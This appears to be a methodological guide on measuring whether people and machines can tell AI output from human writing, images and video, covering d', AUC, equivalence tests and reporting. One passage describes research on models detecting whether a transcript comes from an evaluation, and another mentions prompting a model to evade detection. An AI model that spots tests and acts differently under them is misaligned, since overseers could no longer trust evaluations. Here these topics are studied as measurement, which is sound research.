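For the imaginary judge's two evidence curves, T is 0.38 and the bound is 0.81. The judge's actual AUC is 0.76, which is the highest that evidence allows, so the bound can be higher than any observer could achieve.

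The formula does not say how large T is for real texts. A test result can only show that T is at least a certain size, which comes from turning the formula round:

T ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC))

If we treat the classifier's 92.5% accuracy in pairs as an AUC, T is at least 0.61 for GPT-5's answers. Treated the same way, the human judges' 65% accuracy would show only that T is at least 0.16. Poor performance by people therefore rules out few values of T, while one good observer can rule out most of the low ones.

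T also depends on how much text the observer sees. In the earlier example of an account whose posts each give a d' of 0.2, it grows as follows if the posts are independent:

| Posts seen | T | Highest possible AUC by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

Adding text can never reduce T, because an observer can ignore the extra part. So even if nobody could classify single sentences, people might still be able to classify whole essays. But T does not have to reach 1 for long texts. It may level off if the posts repeat the same habits, and it would stay at 0 for any length if a model reproduced the full range of human writing exactly. The bound alone therefore doesn't establish whether long AI texts can be detected.

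T also depends on which human writing the AI text is compared with. A chatbot's essay could be typical of students in general but unlike the work of the student who submitted it. A teacher who knows that student's writing makes a different comparison, with a different ceiling.

### Choosing human judges

Russell and colleagues found a large difference between two groups of readers. They began with five freelancers from varied backgrounds, who each labelled 60 articles, half of them by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four rarely or never used language models for writing and did about as well as guessing. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost always right. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background to the fifth:

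| Readers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not use language models for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 3% | 3.3 | 4.4 |

The less experienced readers were nearly as confident as the experienced ones. They took any unusual or elegant word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced readers knew which words models overused. The less experienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but AI wrote more grammatically.

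Russell and colleagues chose the experienced group partly because its first member had done well, so the group's results on those 60 articles could exaggerate its skill. But the group then judged four new sets of 60, and its majority vote remained almost perfect. With only nine people, the study cannot show how much of these readers' skill came from using chatbots and how much came from working as an editor or copywriter.

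Skill at detecting one model's articles did not always carry over to the next model. One experienced reader caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's later model o1-pro. When the researchers prompted o1-pro to evade detection, this reader caught none of its 30 articles. The reader relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. The majority vote did not reveal this failure because the other four readers still recognised the articles.

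Asking people how often they use chatbots is a poor way to find good judges. Frequent users in Zhao and colleagues' experiment did better only when they had to find GPT-5's answer, not when they had to find the human one or when the AI answers came from GPT-4. Rathi and colleagues found no significant link between readers' accuracy with Turing-test transcripts and their reported knowledge or experience of language models, but with only 50 readers they could have missed a modest one. Writing with a language model every day may teach people more about its style than asking it occasional questions.

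A group's average score can be close to chance even when some of its members are good judges. In *Is this real?*, 2,203 students each rated 100 real and 100 AI-generated faces, and their average AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If everyone had been guessing, the standard deviation would have been about 0.04, so some students could tell the faces apart, and others probably noticed differences but mistook which faces were real. None of the traits the study measured, including analytical thinking and digital literacy, predicted who would do well.

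Selecting judges by testing them is safer, but only if the final test uses new items. If 100 people guess on 20 items, about two will get at least 15 right. A second set of items would show that it is a mistake to report their 75% as the accuracy of "expert" judges.

The choice of judges depends on the claim being tested. To support a claim about the public, researchers need a broad sample that includes people who are bad at the task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to compare AI with human abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would suit a test of what most adults can detect. A claim that nobody can tell the difference requires the most capable judges available. A publisher that wants to know whether AI manuscripts would get past its editors should use editors as the judges.

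### AI systems as judges

Rathi and colleagues also gave their 616 transcripts to GPT-4o, with the same instructions as the human readers. They report that GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time, significantly less often than people, and conclude that it was less sensitive to the difference between humans and machines. The two error rates do not support that conclusion:

| Judges of the transcripts | AI witnesses judged AI | Human witnesses judged AI | Overall accuracy | d' | c |
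|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53% | 27% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 8% | 49% | 0.73 | 1.04 |

GPT-4o separated human from AI witnesses about as well as people did, but it answered "human" for 81% of the transcripts, which lowered its accuracy because 64% of the witnesses were AI. With equal numbers of human and AI witnesses and no bias towards either answer, GPT-4o and the people would both have scored about 64%. The people's d' pools 50 readers with different criteria, so a typical reader may have been somewhat more sensitive than the d' in the table implies. Even so, most of the 11-point gap in accuracy comes from the criterion and the share of AI witnesses.

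The criterion of an AI judge can depend heavily on the prompt. *Represented but misread* tested six families of fairly small language models on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. One model, OLMo 2, labelled 89% of the chat messages as AI when the answer options were in one order, and none when they were in the other. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. The average shift across all 72 was more than one standard deviation. In the remaining comparisons, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion could not move.

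Sensitivity changed much less, by an average of 0.14 in no consistent direction, which is roughly what signal detection theory predicts. But the criterion often shifted by the wrong amount. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the starting odds of AI by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. Before developers trained them to act as assistants, the models responded too weakly to this information. After that training, five of the six responded too strongly.

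These models also failed to use evidence available to them. A classifier based on word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 for the chat messages and an AUC of at least 0.99 for the other two collections. Simple classifiers could also distinguish human from AI texts by using the models' internal activity while they processed the texts. Yet the trained models' answers to the same basic prompt had d' values between −1.01 and 0.68. In several cases, the models gave more weight to "AI" for human texts than for AI ones. Showing them 16 labelled examples usually helped, so part of the problem was that they associated the label "AI" with the wrong features of text.

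In a pilot test, larger models had very high criteria for labelling a message as AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had written some of the chat messages, labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI. But its confidence ratings for the whole set of messages gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. Human participants in a separate experiment had an AUC of 0.82 with the same messages. With some prompts, Claude therefore ranked the messages at least as well as people did, which its labels alone would not have shown.

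Researchers who use an AI judge should show each item with the answer options in both orders, ask for a graded rating, and report the exact model and prompt. They should also be cautious about the judge's explanations. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's explanations listed an analytical tone and greater detail as signs of AI writing, but it tended to choose texts with those features as the human ones.

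### Comparing people with machines fairly

The same judge could classify 67% of single items correctly and have an AUC of 0.76, so a paper that reports the first figure for people and the second for a detector hasn't shown that the detector is better. A lean towards answering "human" can lower the percentage correct, but it doesn't affect the AUC. A fair comparison reports either an AUC for both, which requires people to give ratings, or hit and false-alarm rates for both.

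Tuning a detector's threshold creates a similar advantage, just as moving the imaginary judge's criterion from 1 to 0 raises accuracy from 62% to 69% without increasing sensitivity. Researchers who tune a detector's threshold should do so on separate items, and should either adjust people's ratings in the same way or compare AUCs.

*Is this real?* has the opposite mismatch, since it reports an AUC for people but only fixed labels for detectors. Its direct comparison uses labels for both:

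| Material | Judge | Fakes caught | Real items called fake | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Students | 31% | 33% | 49% | −0.06 |
| Faces | Detector | 97% | 3% | 97% | 3.8 |
| Videos | Students | 50% | 25% | 63% | 0.67 |
| Videos | Detector | 83% | 86% | 49% | −0.13 |

The video detector's threshold was poorly set, so it labeled almost every video fake. Its hit rate was also slightly lower than its false-alarm rate, so at that threshold it showed no ability to tell fake videos from real ones.

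The paper concludes that machines are better with images and people with videos, but the choice of detector explains the results at least as well. The researchers avoided video detectors trained on the collection their test videos came from. Nearly all the videos in earlier experiments by Groh and colleagues were made for the same contest as that collection, and in those experiments the contest's winning detector had an AUC of 0.957 on 50 videos. The new result shows that one older detector failed on unfamiliar material, not that machines in general are poor at video.

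#### The same items, shares and instructions

People and machines should judge the same items, or random samples from the same set, and the share of AI items should be the same for both. If people and a detector both had the imaginary judge's hit and false-alarm rates, the detector would seem 14 percentage points more accurate when 10% of its items were AI-generated and half of the people's were.

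*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI system. In practice, developers often try many prompts on a model but give people the first wording they think of. Research on whether models can tell tests from real use shows how much prompts can matter. In these studies, a model reads a record of an AI system at work and says whether it comes from an evaluation (the signal) or from ordinary use.

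*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early study of this kind, by Needham and colleagues (2025), tested nine models with a fixed set of questions and found AUCs of up to 0.83. For each model, Li and colleagues tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20 and kept the one that worked best on a fifth of the records. Using a fixed set instead lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. If people answered one untested question while each model got its best combination, part of any difference between people and models would come from this search for questions.

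The number of answers also affects the comparison between people and models. Li and colleagues average a model's yes-or-no answers to as many as five questions, so its score can have up to six levels and give several points on an ROC curve. A person who answers one yes-or-no question gives only one point. Asking people for ratings, or asking them the same five questions, would remove this difference.

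Even the choice of material within one category can change the result. Every judge Li and colleagues tested rated records of real use as less test-like when they came from Claude Opus 4.5 than when they came from other models. Which model was in the record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. If a human baseline used records from a different mix of models, that alone could change how people and machines rank.

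#### Individuals and crowds

A crowd can do much better than its members. If five people with the imaginary judge's d' and criterion vote independently on each item, the majority still catches 50% of the AI items, but its false-alarm rate is 3%, compared with 16% for each member. Its d' is about 1.9, compared with 1 for each member. If the members had no lean, each would be right 69% of the time and the majority 82%. These gains are smaller when people make the same mistakes. A study that sets a vote of five people against one run of one model therefore compares a group with an individual.

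One deepfake study reports both individual and group results. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two collections of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. DF40 consists mainly of clear, front-facing clips from YouTube. For CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking coffee, and the researchers swapped their faces. A hundred people judged each collection, and each person rated 60 videos on a five-point scale. The detectors judged all 1,000. These were the accuracies, with the AUC in brackets:

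| Judge | DF40 | CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74% (0.82) | 78% (0.85) |
| Average detector | 61% (0.69) | 54% (0.58) |
| People combined | 89% (0.95) | 93% (0.98) |
| Detectors combined | 87% (0.95) | 61% (0.70) |
| People and detectors combined | 94% (0.99) | 92% (0.98) |

On DF40, the average person beat the average detector by 13 points, but people's combined judgments beat the detectors' combined outputs by only two, and the AUCs for the two combined groups were almost the same. Comparing people's combined judgments with the average detector would have produced a misleading gap of 28 points. On CharadesDF, people were far ahead in both comparisons, so their advantage there does not depend on whether judgments are combined.

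About six people and all 95 detectors rated each video, so combining ratings helped the people more per judge. Postiglione and colleagues also gave more weight to judges who had been right about other videos. This requires videos with known answers, which a newsroom or court might not have.

The average detector is also an odd one to compare with people, because nobody choosing a detector would pick one at random. The researchers trained 32 designs on three collections of videos and dropped one version that did not work. Accuracy on DF40 varied widely among the rest, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The result supports the claim that a typical person did better than a typical detector from this list. To decide whether a detector should replace people, researchers would have to choose the best one on separate videos and then compare it with people.

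Some detectors had an advantage on DF40 because one of the three training collections came from the same source as the test videos. None of them had trained on CharadesDF. People had no training on either collection, and their accuracy was slightly higher on CharadesDF. Testing on both familiar and unfamiliar material, as Postiglione and colleagues did, shows how far a detector's score depends on having seen similar examples.

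People and detectors also made different mistakes. Of the 27 confident mistakes in the people's combined judgments, 22 were fakes judged to be real. All eight confident mistakes in the detectors' combined judgments were real videos judged to be fake. No video led both groups to a confident mistake, which helps explain why combining them worked so well on DF40. On CharadesDF, the mixed group was no more accurate than people alone.

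#### What to report about the human baseline

Readers can check a comparison only if they know who the people were and what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the resources they could use, and any important differences between their test and the model's. If a report has no human baseline, the standard calls for an explanation of why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

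A detection study also needs to report how much experience the judges had with the kind of AI they were judging, whether they received examples or feedback, how long they spent on each item, and how the researchers combined their answers. For a machine detector, it needs to report the version, the training material, the prompts the researchers tried, and the items they used to set the threshold.

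## Analysing the result and supporting a claim of no difference

When judges score close to 50% and a significance test gives a p-value above 0.05, guessing could plausibly have produced the result. A real ability to detect AI output might have produced it too, especially in a small study. The test therefore doesn't show that people cannot tell AI output from human output, although researchers often conclude that it does.

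### Why a non-significant result is not enough

In the 2026 Turing test with two witnesses, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates, so judges picked the human in the other 59 (54.6%). The standard error is √(0.546 × 0.454/108), or 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 45% to 64%, which corresponds to a d' between −0.17 and 0.51. If the judges' true accuracy had been 60%, a study of this size would have given a non-significant result about 45% of the time.

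GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games with Prolific participants. Judges were right 58% of the time, with an interval of 47% to 69%. The top of that range corresponds to a d' of 0.70, more than two-thirds of the imaginary judge's sensitivity. Jones and Bergen nevertheless call this win rate indistinguishable from that of humans, because it was not significantly below 50%.

Under that rule, a small study is easier to pass than a large one. With only 20 games, judges could be right in 14 (70%) and the result would still not be statistically significant.

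The mistake is also common outside AI research. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

### Testing for equivalence

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population. Researchers can, however, use an equivalence test to show that a difference is too small to matter. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

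The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, known as TOST. For a forced-choice test, the steps are:

1. Before collecting data, choose an equivalence margin, such as 5 percentage points either side of 50%.
2. Calculate the judges' accuracy and its standard error.
3. Test whether accuracy is above 45%, by dividing (accuracy − 0.45) by the standard error. The result must exceed 1.645.
4. Test whether accuracy is below 55%, by dividing (0.55 − accuracy) by the standard error. This result must also exceed 1.645.
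5. Claim equivalence only if accuracy passes both tests.

Suppose judges get 459 of 900 independent pairs right, or 51%. The standard error is 1.67 points, so the score is 3.6 standard errors above 45% and 2.4 below 55%. Both distances exceed the 1.64 needed for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the researchers can claim equivalence within 5 points of chance. An easier way to reach the same answer is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval, here 48.3% to 53.7%, lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at its own end.

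For LLaMa's 108 games with undergraduates, the 90% interval is 47% to 62%, which goes well past 55%. Even if judges had been right in exactly 54 games, the interval would have been 42% to 58%. The study was therefore too small to show equivalence within 5 points, however accurate the judges were.

A result can differ from chance and still be equivalent to it for practical purposes. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WitnessGym*, provide two useful examples. They had an AI system insert bugs into real software, then asked two AI models to tell these code changes from changes that had caused real bugs in the past. Before looking at the results, a reader can see what would count as success, because the paper requires each 90% interval to lie between 45% and 55%. Together with the Turing test, their data illustrate all four outcomes that Lakens describes:

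| Judges and task | Accuracy | 90% interval | Different from chance? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, pairs of code changes | 51.6% | 49.1–54.2% | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single code changes | 52.1% | 50.5–53.7% | Yes | Yes |
| People, GPT-4.5 with persona | 27.2% | 22.6–31.8% | Yes | No |
| Undergraduates, LLaMa with persona | 54.6% | 46.7–62.5% | No | No |

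Only the last row is inconclusive. Qi and colleagues say that their result concerns two AI judges under one protocol and does not establish that inserted and historical bugs are equivalent in general.

Some claims need only one of the two tests. To show that judges cannot reliably pick out a machine, researchers have to rule out high accuracy but not low accuracy. In the 15-minute Turing test, judges were right in 67 of 151 games against LLaMa, with a 90% interval of 38% to 51%. This result is good evidence that these judges could not identify LLaMa. It does not show that they found no difference, because the interval extends down to 38%, and accuracy that low would mean that they noticed a difference and misread it.

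### How many judgements a claim needs

For a forced-choice test with a margin of m, the number of independent judgements required is

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

The 0.25 is the variance of a single guess. The 1.645 sets the error rate of each test at 5%, and the 1.28 gives an 80% chance of passing both if true accuracy is exactly 50%. A margin of 5 points requires about 860 judgements, and a margin of 3 points about 2,400. If true accuracy is 52%, a study with a 5-point margin needs about 1,700 judgements for the same 80% chance. R Documentation's *OneSampleProportion.Equivalence* describes a free function for this kind of calculation.

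A margin in percentage points has different meanings in different designs. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d' of 0.18 in a forced-choice test but 0.25 in a single-item test. If judges in the single-item test lean strongly towards "human", with a criterion of 1, the same 55% allows a d' of 0.41. Researchers should therefore set the margin in d' or AUC, then work out what it means for their design:

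| Margin in d' | Accuracy in pairs | Accuracy with single items, no bias | Pairs needed | Single items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 52.0% | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 54.0% | 670 | 1,350 |
| 0.3 | 58.4% | 56.0% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 59.9% | 110 | 220 |

A forced-choice test needs half as many trials as a single-item test because, for the same number of trials, its estimate of d' has half the variance. When accuracy is near 50%, its variance over n pairs is 0.25/n. Converting accuracy to z multiplies the variance by 2π, and multiplying z by √2 to get d' doubles it, so the variance of d' is π/n. In a single-item test with n trials, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate each come from n/2 items, so each has a variance of 0.5/n, or π/n after conversion to z. Subtracting one z from the other to get d' adds their variances, giving 2π/n.

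But each pair contains two items, so judges read, watch or listen to the same number of items in both designs. If reading takes most of the time, the forced-choice test saves little time. Its main advantage is that judges' bias towards answering "human" doesn't reduce its precision, whereas a single-item test whose judges have a criterion of 1 needs about 45% more trials than the table shows. For larger differences, ASTM's standard explains how to estimate the variance of d', and the free package *sensR: Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination* (2023) computes power and sample sizes for both designs.

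Statistics cannot determine how small a difference has to be before it stops mattering. Medical researchers sometimes decide this by asking patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale of back pain as the change at which patients say they feel slightly better instead of the same. Compusense's *Equivalence bounds for sensory applications based on consumer product evaluation* (2017) describes a similar product test that used four grades of upholstery foam to find out which differences matter to consumers.

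For AI output, the margin should depend on how people will encounter the material. A difference with a d' of 0.18 is hard to notice in one social media post, but the evidence can add up over many posts from the same account. When researchers have no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference they have the resources to detect, and stating the margin in the abstract next to the claim of equivalence.

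### Repeated judges and repeated items

These sample sizes assume that every judgement is independent. In most studies, each person judges many items and many people judge each item. If each judge gives m answers, and the correctness of any two answers from the same judge has a correlation of r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

For example, 43 people who judge 20 pairs each give 860 judgements. With a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so those judgements are equivalent to about 440 independent ones.

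*BEAGLE* (2026) describes an AI system that imitates beginners learning to program. In a single-item test, 71 people watched programs being written step by step and labelled each as the work of a real student or an AI. They were right in 450 of 852 cases (52.8%). The paper first treats the p-value of 0.053 as a sign that the two were hard to tell apart, although one more right answer would have brought it below 0.05.

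It then runs a proper equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 in d'. The estimate is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.087, so the 90% interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.29, just inside the margin. But that standard error treats all 852 answers as independent, although each person gave 12. A correlation of about 0.02 between the answers of the same person would widen the interval enough to extend past the margin. The margin is also fairly generous, since at a d' of 0.3 judges would pick the AI version in 58% of pairs.

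The number of items also limits how far a result generalises. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, yet many compare equally small sets of stimuli. A thousand judges who all see the same five pairs can give a precise answer about those five pairs, but not about AI output in general.

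In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), 56 to 59 people answered each of five questions by trying to identify the human-written critique of a painting. Their overall accuracy was 51.4%, which the paper describes as close to guessing. The p-values for the separate questions imply accuracies of about 51%, 60%, 53%, 32% and 63%. On the fourth question, people did significantly worse than chance (p = 0.008). Treating all 286 answers as independent gives a 90% interval of 47% to 56%. Treating the five questions as a sample of possible questions gives roughly 40% to 63%, which is the better guide to how people would do with other critiques.

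The same paper applies a looser standard, which it attributes to Turing. An AI passes if at least 30% of judges take its work for human, so judges could be right 70% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 0.74 in a paired test.

A mixed model deals with judges and items together by estimating how much each group varies as well as the average. For a single-item test, researchers can fit a probit regression, which predicts the z-score of the probability that a judge says "AI". In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistics program R, the model is

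says_AI ~ is_AI + (is_AI | judge) + (1 | item)

With is_AI coded as 0.5 for AI items and −0.5 for human ones, the slope estimates d' and the intercept estimates −c. The term for judges lets each judge have a different sensitivity and criterion, as in the model that *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* used for a detection task. If the items are coded as 1 and 0 instead, as *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information* did in a study of antibiotics, the intercept is minus the line's distance above the human mean, which is −1 for the imaginary judge instead of −0.5.

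Including a term for items makes the slope larger, because the model then measures d' against only the noise that remains after accounting for variation among items. Dividing the slope by √(1 + v), where v is the variance among items, restores the usual scale. For instance, a slope of 1.22 with an item variance of 0.5 corresponds to a d' of 1. AI and human items may also vary by different amounts. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* found that a model with one shared variance gave an estimate between the two true variances, so a model that estimates them separately is worth fitting.

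For a forced-choice test, the model can predict the answer "first" from the AI item's position, coded in the same way, with the slope divided by √2. Qi and colleagues used a simpler method, a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of related judgements instead of single answers.

Ignoring variation between these groups raised the rate of false positives from 5% to between 20% and 50% in simulations by *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*. In an equivalence test, ignoring this variation makes the interval too narrow, so researchers claim equivalence too easily. Accounting for items does not always change the results. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, which had listeners rate 18 pieces of human and AI music, added a term for pieces as a check and found the same results. Researchers can find out whether items matter only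 by fitting a model that includes them.

### What an average can hide

Researchers should report the spread of scores among judges as well as the average, because an average near chance can hide a few judges who can plainly tell the difference. Suppose 95 of 100 judges guess and the other five are right 95% of the time. The average is about 52%, and a large enough study would find it equivalent to chance within 5 points. Russell and colleagues found five readers about as accurate as those five judges. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* found that people with exceptional face recognition skills beat ordinary adults at spotting synthetic faces in both of its designs.

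A few obviously flawed items can raise accuracy above chance even when judges can't distinguish the rest. If 10% of AI images have an obvious flaw and the others are indistinguishable from human images, judges will get 55% of pairs right on average. If the researchers discard the flawed images before the test, accuracy will average 50%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one describes only the selected images, so researchers need to report how many outputs the model produced and how they chose among them.

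When a system or prompt is selected for its high score, that score is partly luck. If 35 model-prompt combinations would each win 40% of games in the long run, and each plays 20 games, the top scorer will probably win more than 60%. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt in an exploratory study but tested it in new games, so luck in the selection did not inflate their estimate.

Careless judges also push accuracy towards 50%. If 30% of them click at random and the others are right 57% of the time, average accuracy is 54.9%. In most experiments, carelessness makes it harder for researchers to show what they hoped to show, but it helps them when they hope to find no difference. Attention checks should therefore test whether people read or watched the items, for example by asking about their content. Excluding people for poor detection scores would bias the result.

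A weak AI control can show that judges were paying attention and that the design works. In the 2024 Turing test, Jones and Bergen allowed GPT-4 to pass only if judges could reliably detect ELIZA. Qi and colleagues added clumsy, unnecessary code to 100 of the inserted bugs, and their AI judges picked out the altered versions in 92% and 84.5% of comparisons. Such controls show that judges can detect a large difference, but judges might still miss a small one. Adding a control that pilot judges identify about 60% of the time would be more informative.

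Corrections for hit and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1 can also bias the result towards no difference. In their 2023 test, Jones and Bergen used the same correction as Josephs and colleagues, which adds half a right answer and half a wrong one. With this correction, a perfect judge gets a d' of 1.9 after two items of each kind, but 4.0 after 20. *Visual perceptual learning is effective in the illusory far* instead replaced rates of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99, which gives a perfect judge 4.7 regardless of the number of items. With four items of each kind, the half-answer correction would give the imaginary judge an average d' of 0.83 instead of 1. A mixed model avoids the problem because it doesn't calculate a separate d' for each person.

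### A reporting checklist

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The judges and material it covers, and the equivalence margin in d' or AUC, fixed before data collection |
| AI items | Model version, prompt, number of outputs produced, and how the researchers selected them |
| Human items | Source, and which features the researchers matched to the AI items |
| Judges | Number, recruitment, experience with AI, and the rule for excluding people |
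| Task | What appeared on the screen, the exact question, the possible answers and the time allowed |
| Information | What judges knew about the presence and share of AI items, and any examples or feedback |
| Controls | Results of attention checks, and accuracy with a weaker AI |
| Forced-choice results | Right and wrong answers for each position of the AI item, and d' with its interval |
| Single-item results | Numbers of AI and human items given each answer, and d', c and AUC with their intervals |
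| Analysis | Treatment of repeated judges and items, "not sure" answers, and rates of 0 or 1 |
| Variation | The spread of results among judges and among items |
| Data | Every answer, with labels for the judge and the item |

### Reading a published claim

A journalist might use the headline "Diners can't tell AI restaurant reviews from real ones" and report that AI reviews fooled people 69% of the time. A reader with access to the paper can check the claim in a few minutes.

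The study used a single-item test, so the 69% is a pass rate. The abstract calls the task "forced choice", but according to the methods section, 200 adults saw 20 reviews one at a time and pressed "AI" or "human".

The next step is to recover the hit and false-alarm rates. A pass rate of 69% means a hit rate of 31%. The paper does not give the false-alarm rate, but it reports an overall accuracy of 57.5% for ten AI and ten human reviews. Because the numbers are equal, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two kinds, so people recognised 2 × 57.5 − 31 = 84% of the human reviews, which makes the false-alarm rate 16%. If the paper had tested only AI reviews, there would be no false-alarm rate to recover and the check would have to stop.

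The two rates give a d' of 0.50 and a criterion of 0.75. The participants leaned heavily towards answering "human", but they could tell the reviews apart somewhat, equivalent to picking the AI review in 64% of pairs. If all 4,000 answers were independent, the 95% interval for d' would be 0.41 to 0.59. The true interval is wider because participants gave more than one answer each and there were only 20 reviews, but even an interval twice as wide would be well above zero.

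Comparing this d' with one from another study requires more care, because unequal variances can make a shift in the criterion look like a change in sensitivity. In simulations from *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, adding trials made this error more frequent.

The next things to check are the prevalence of AI reviews and the instructions. Half of the reviews were AI-generated, and participants knew that some were. If 10% of the reviews on a real website came from AI, and people kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, only 18% of their "AI" verdicts would be right. Because the researchers asked everyone to look for AI, the study cannot show how many diners would become suspicious on their own. The researchers also chose the ten most natural AI reviews out of 50, so the result applies to reviews selected for seeming natural.

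These data show at most that 200 adults who knew to look for AI could tell ten selected AI reviews from ten human ones slightly better than chance, although they mistook most of the AI reviews for human ones. A fair headline would be "Diners miss most AI restaurant reviews, but do better than guessing".
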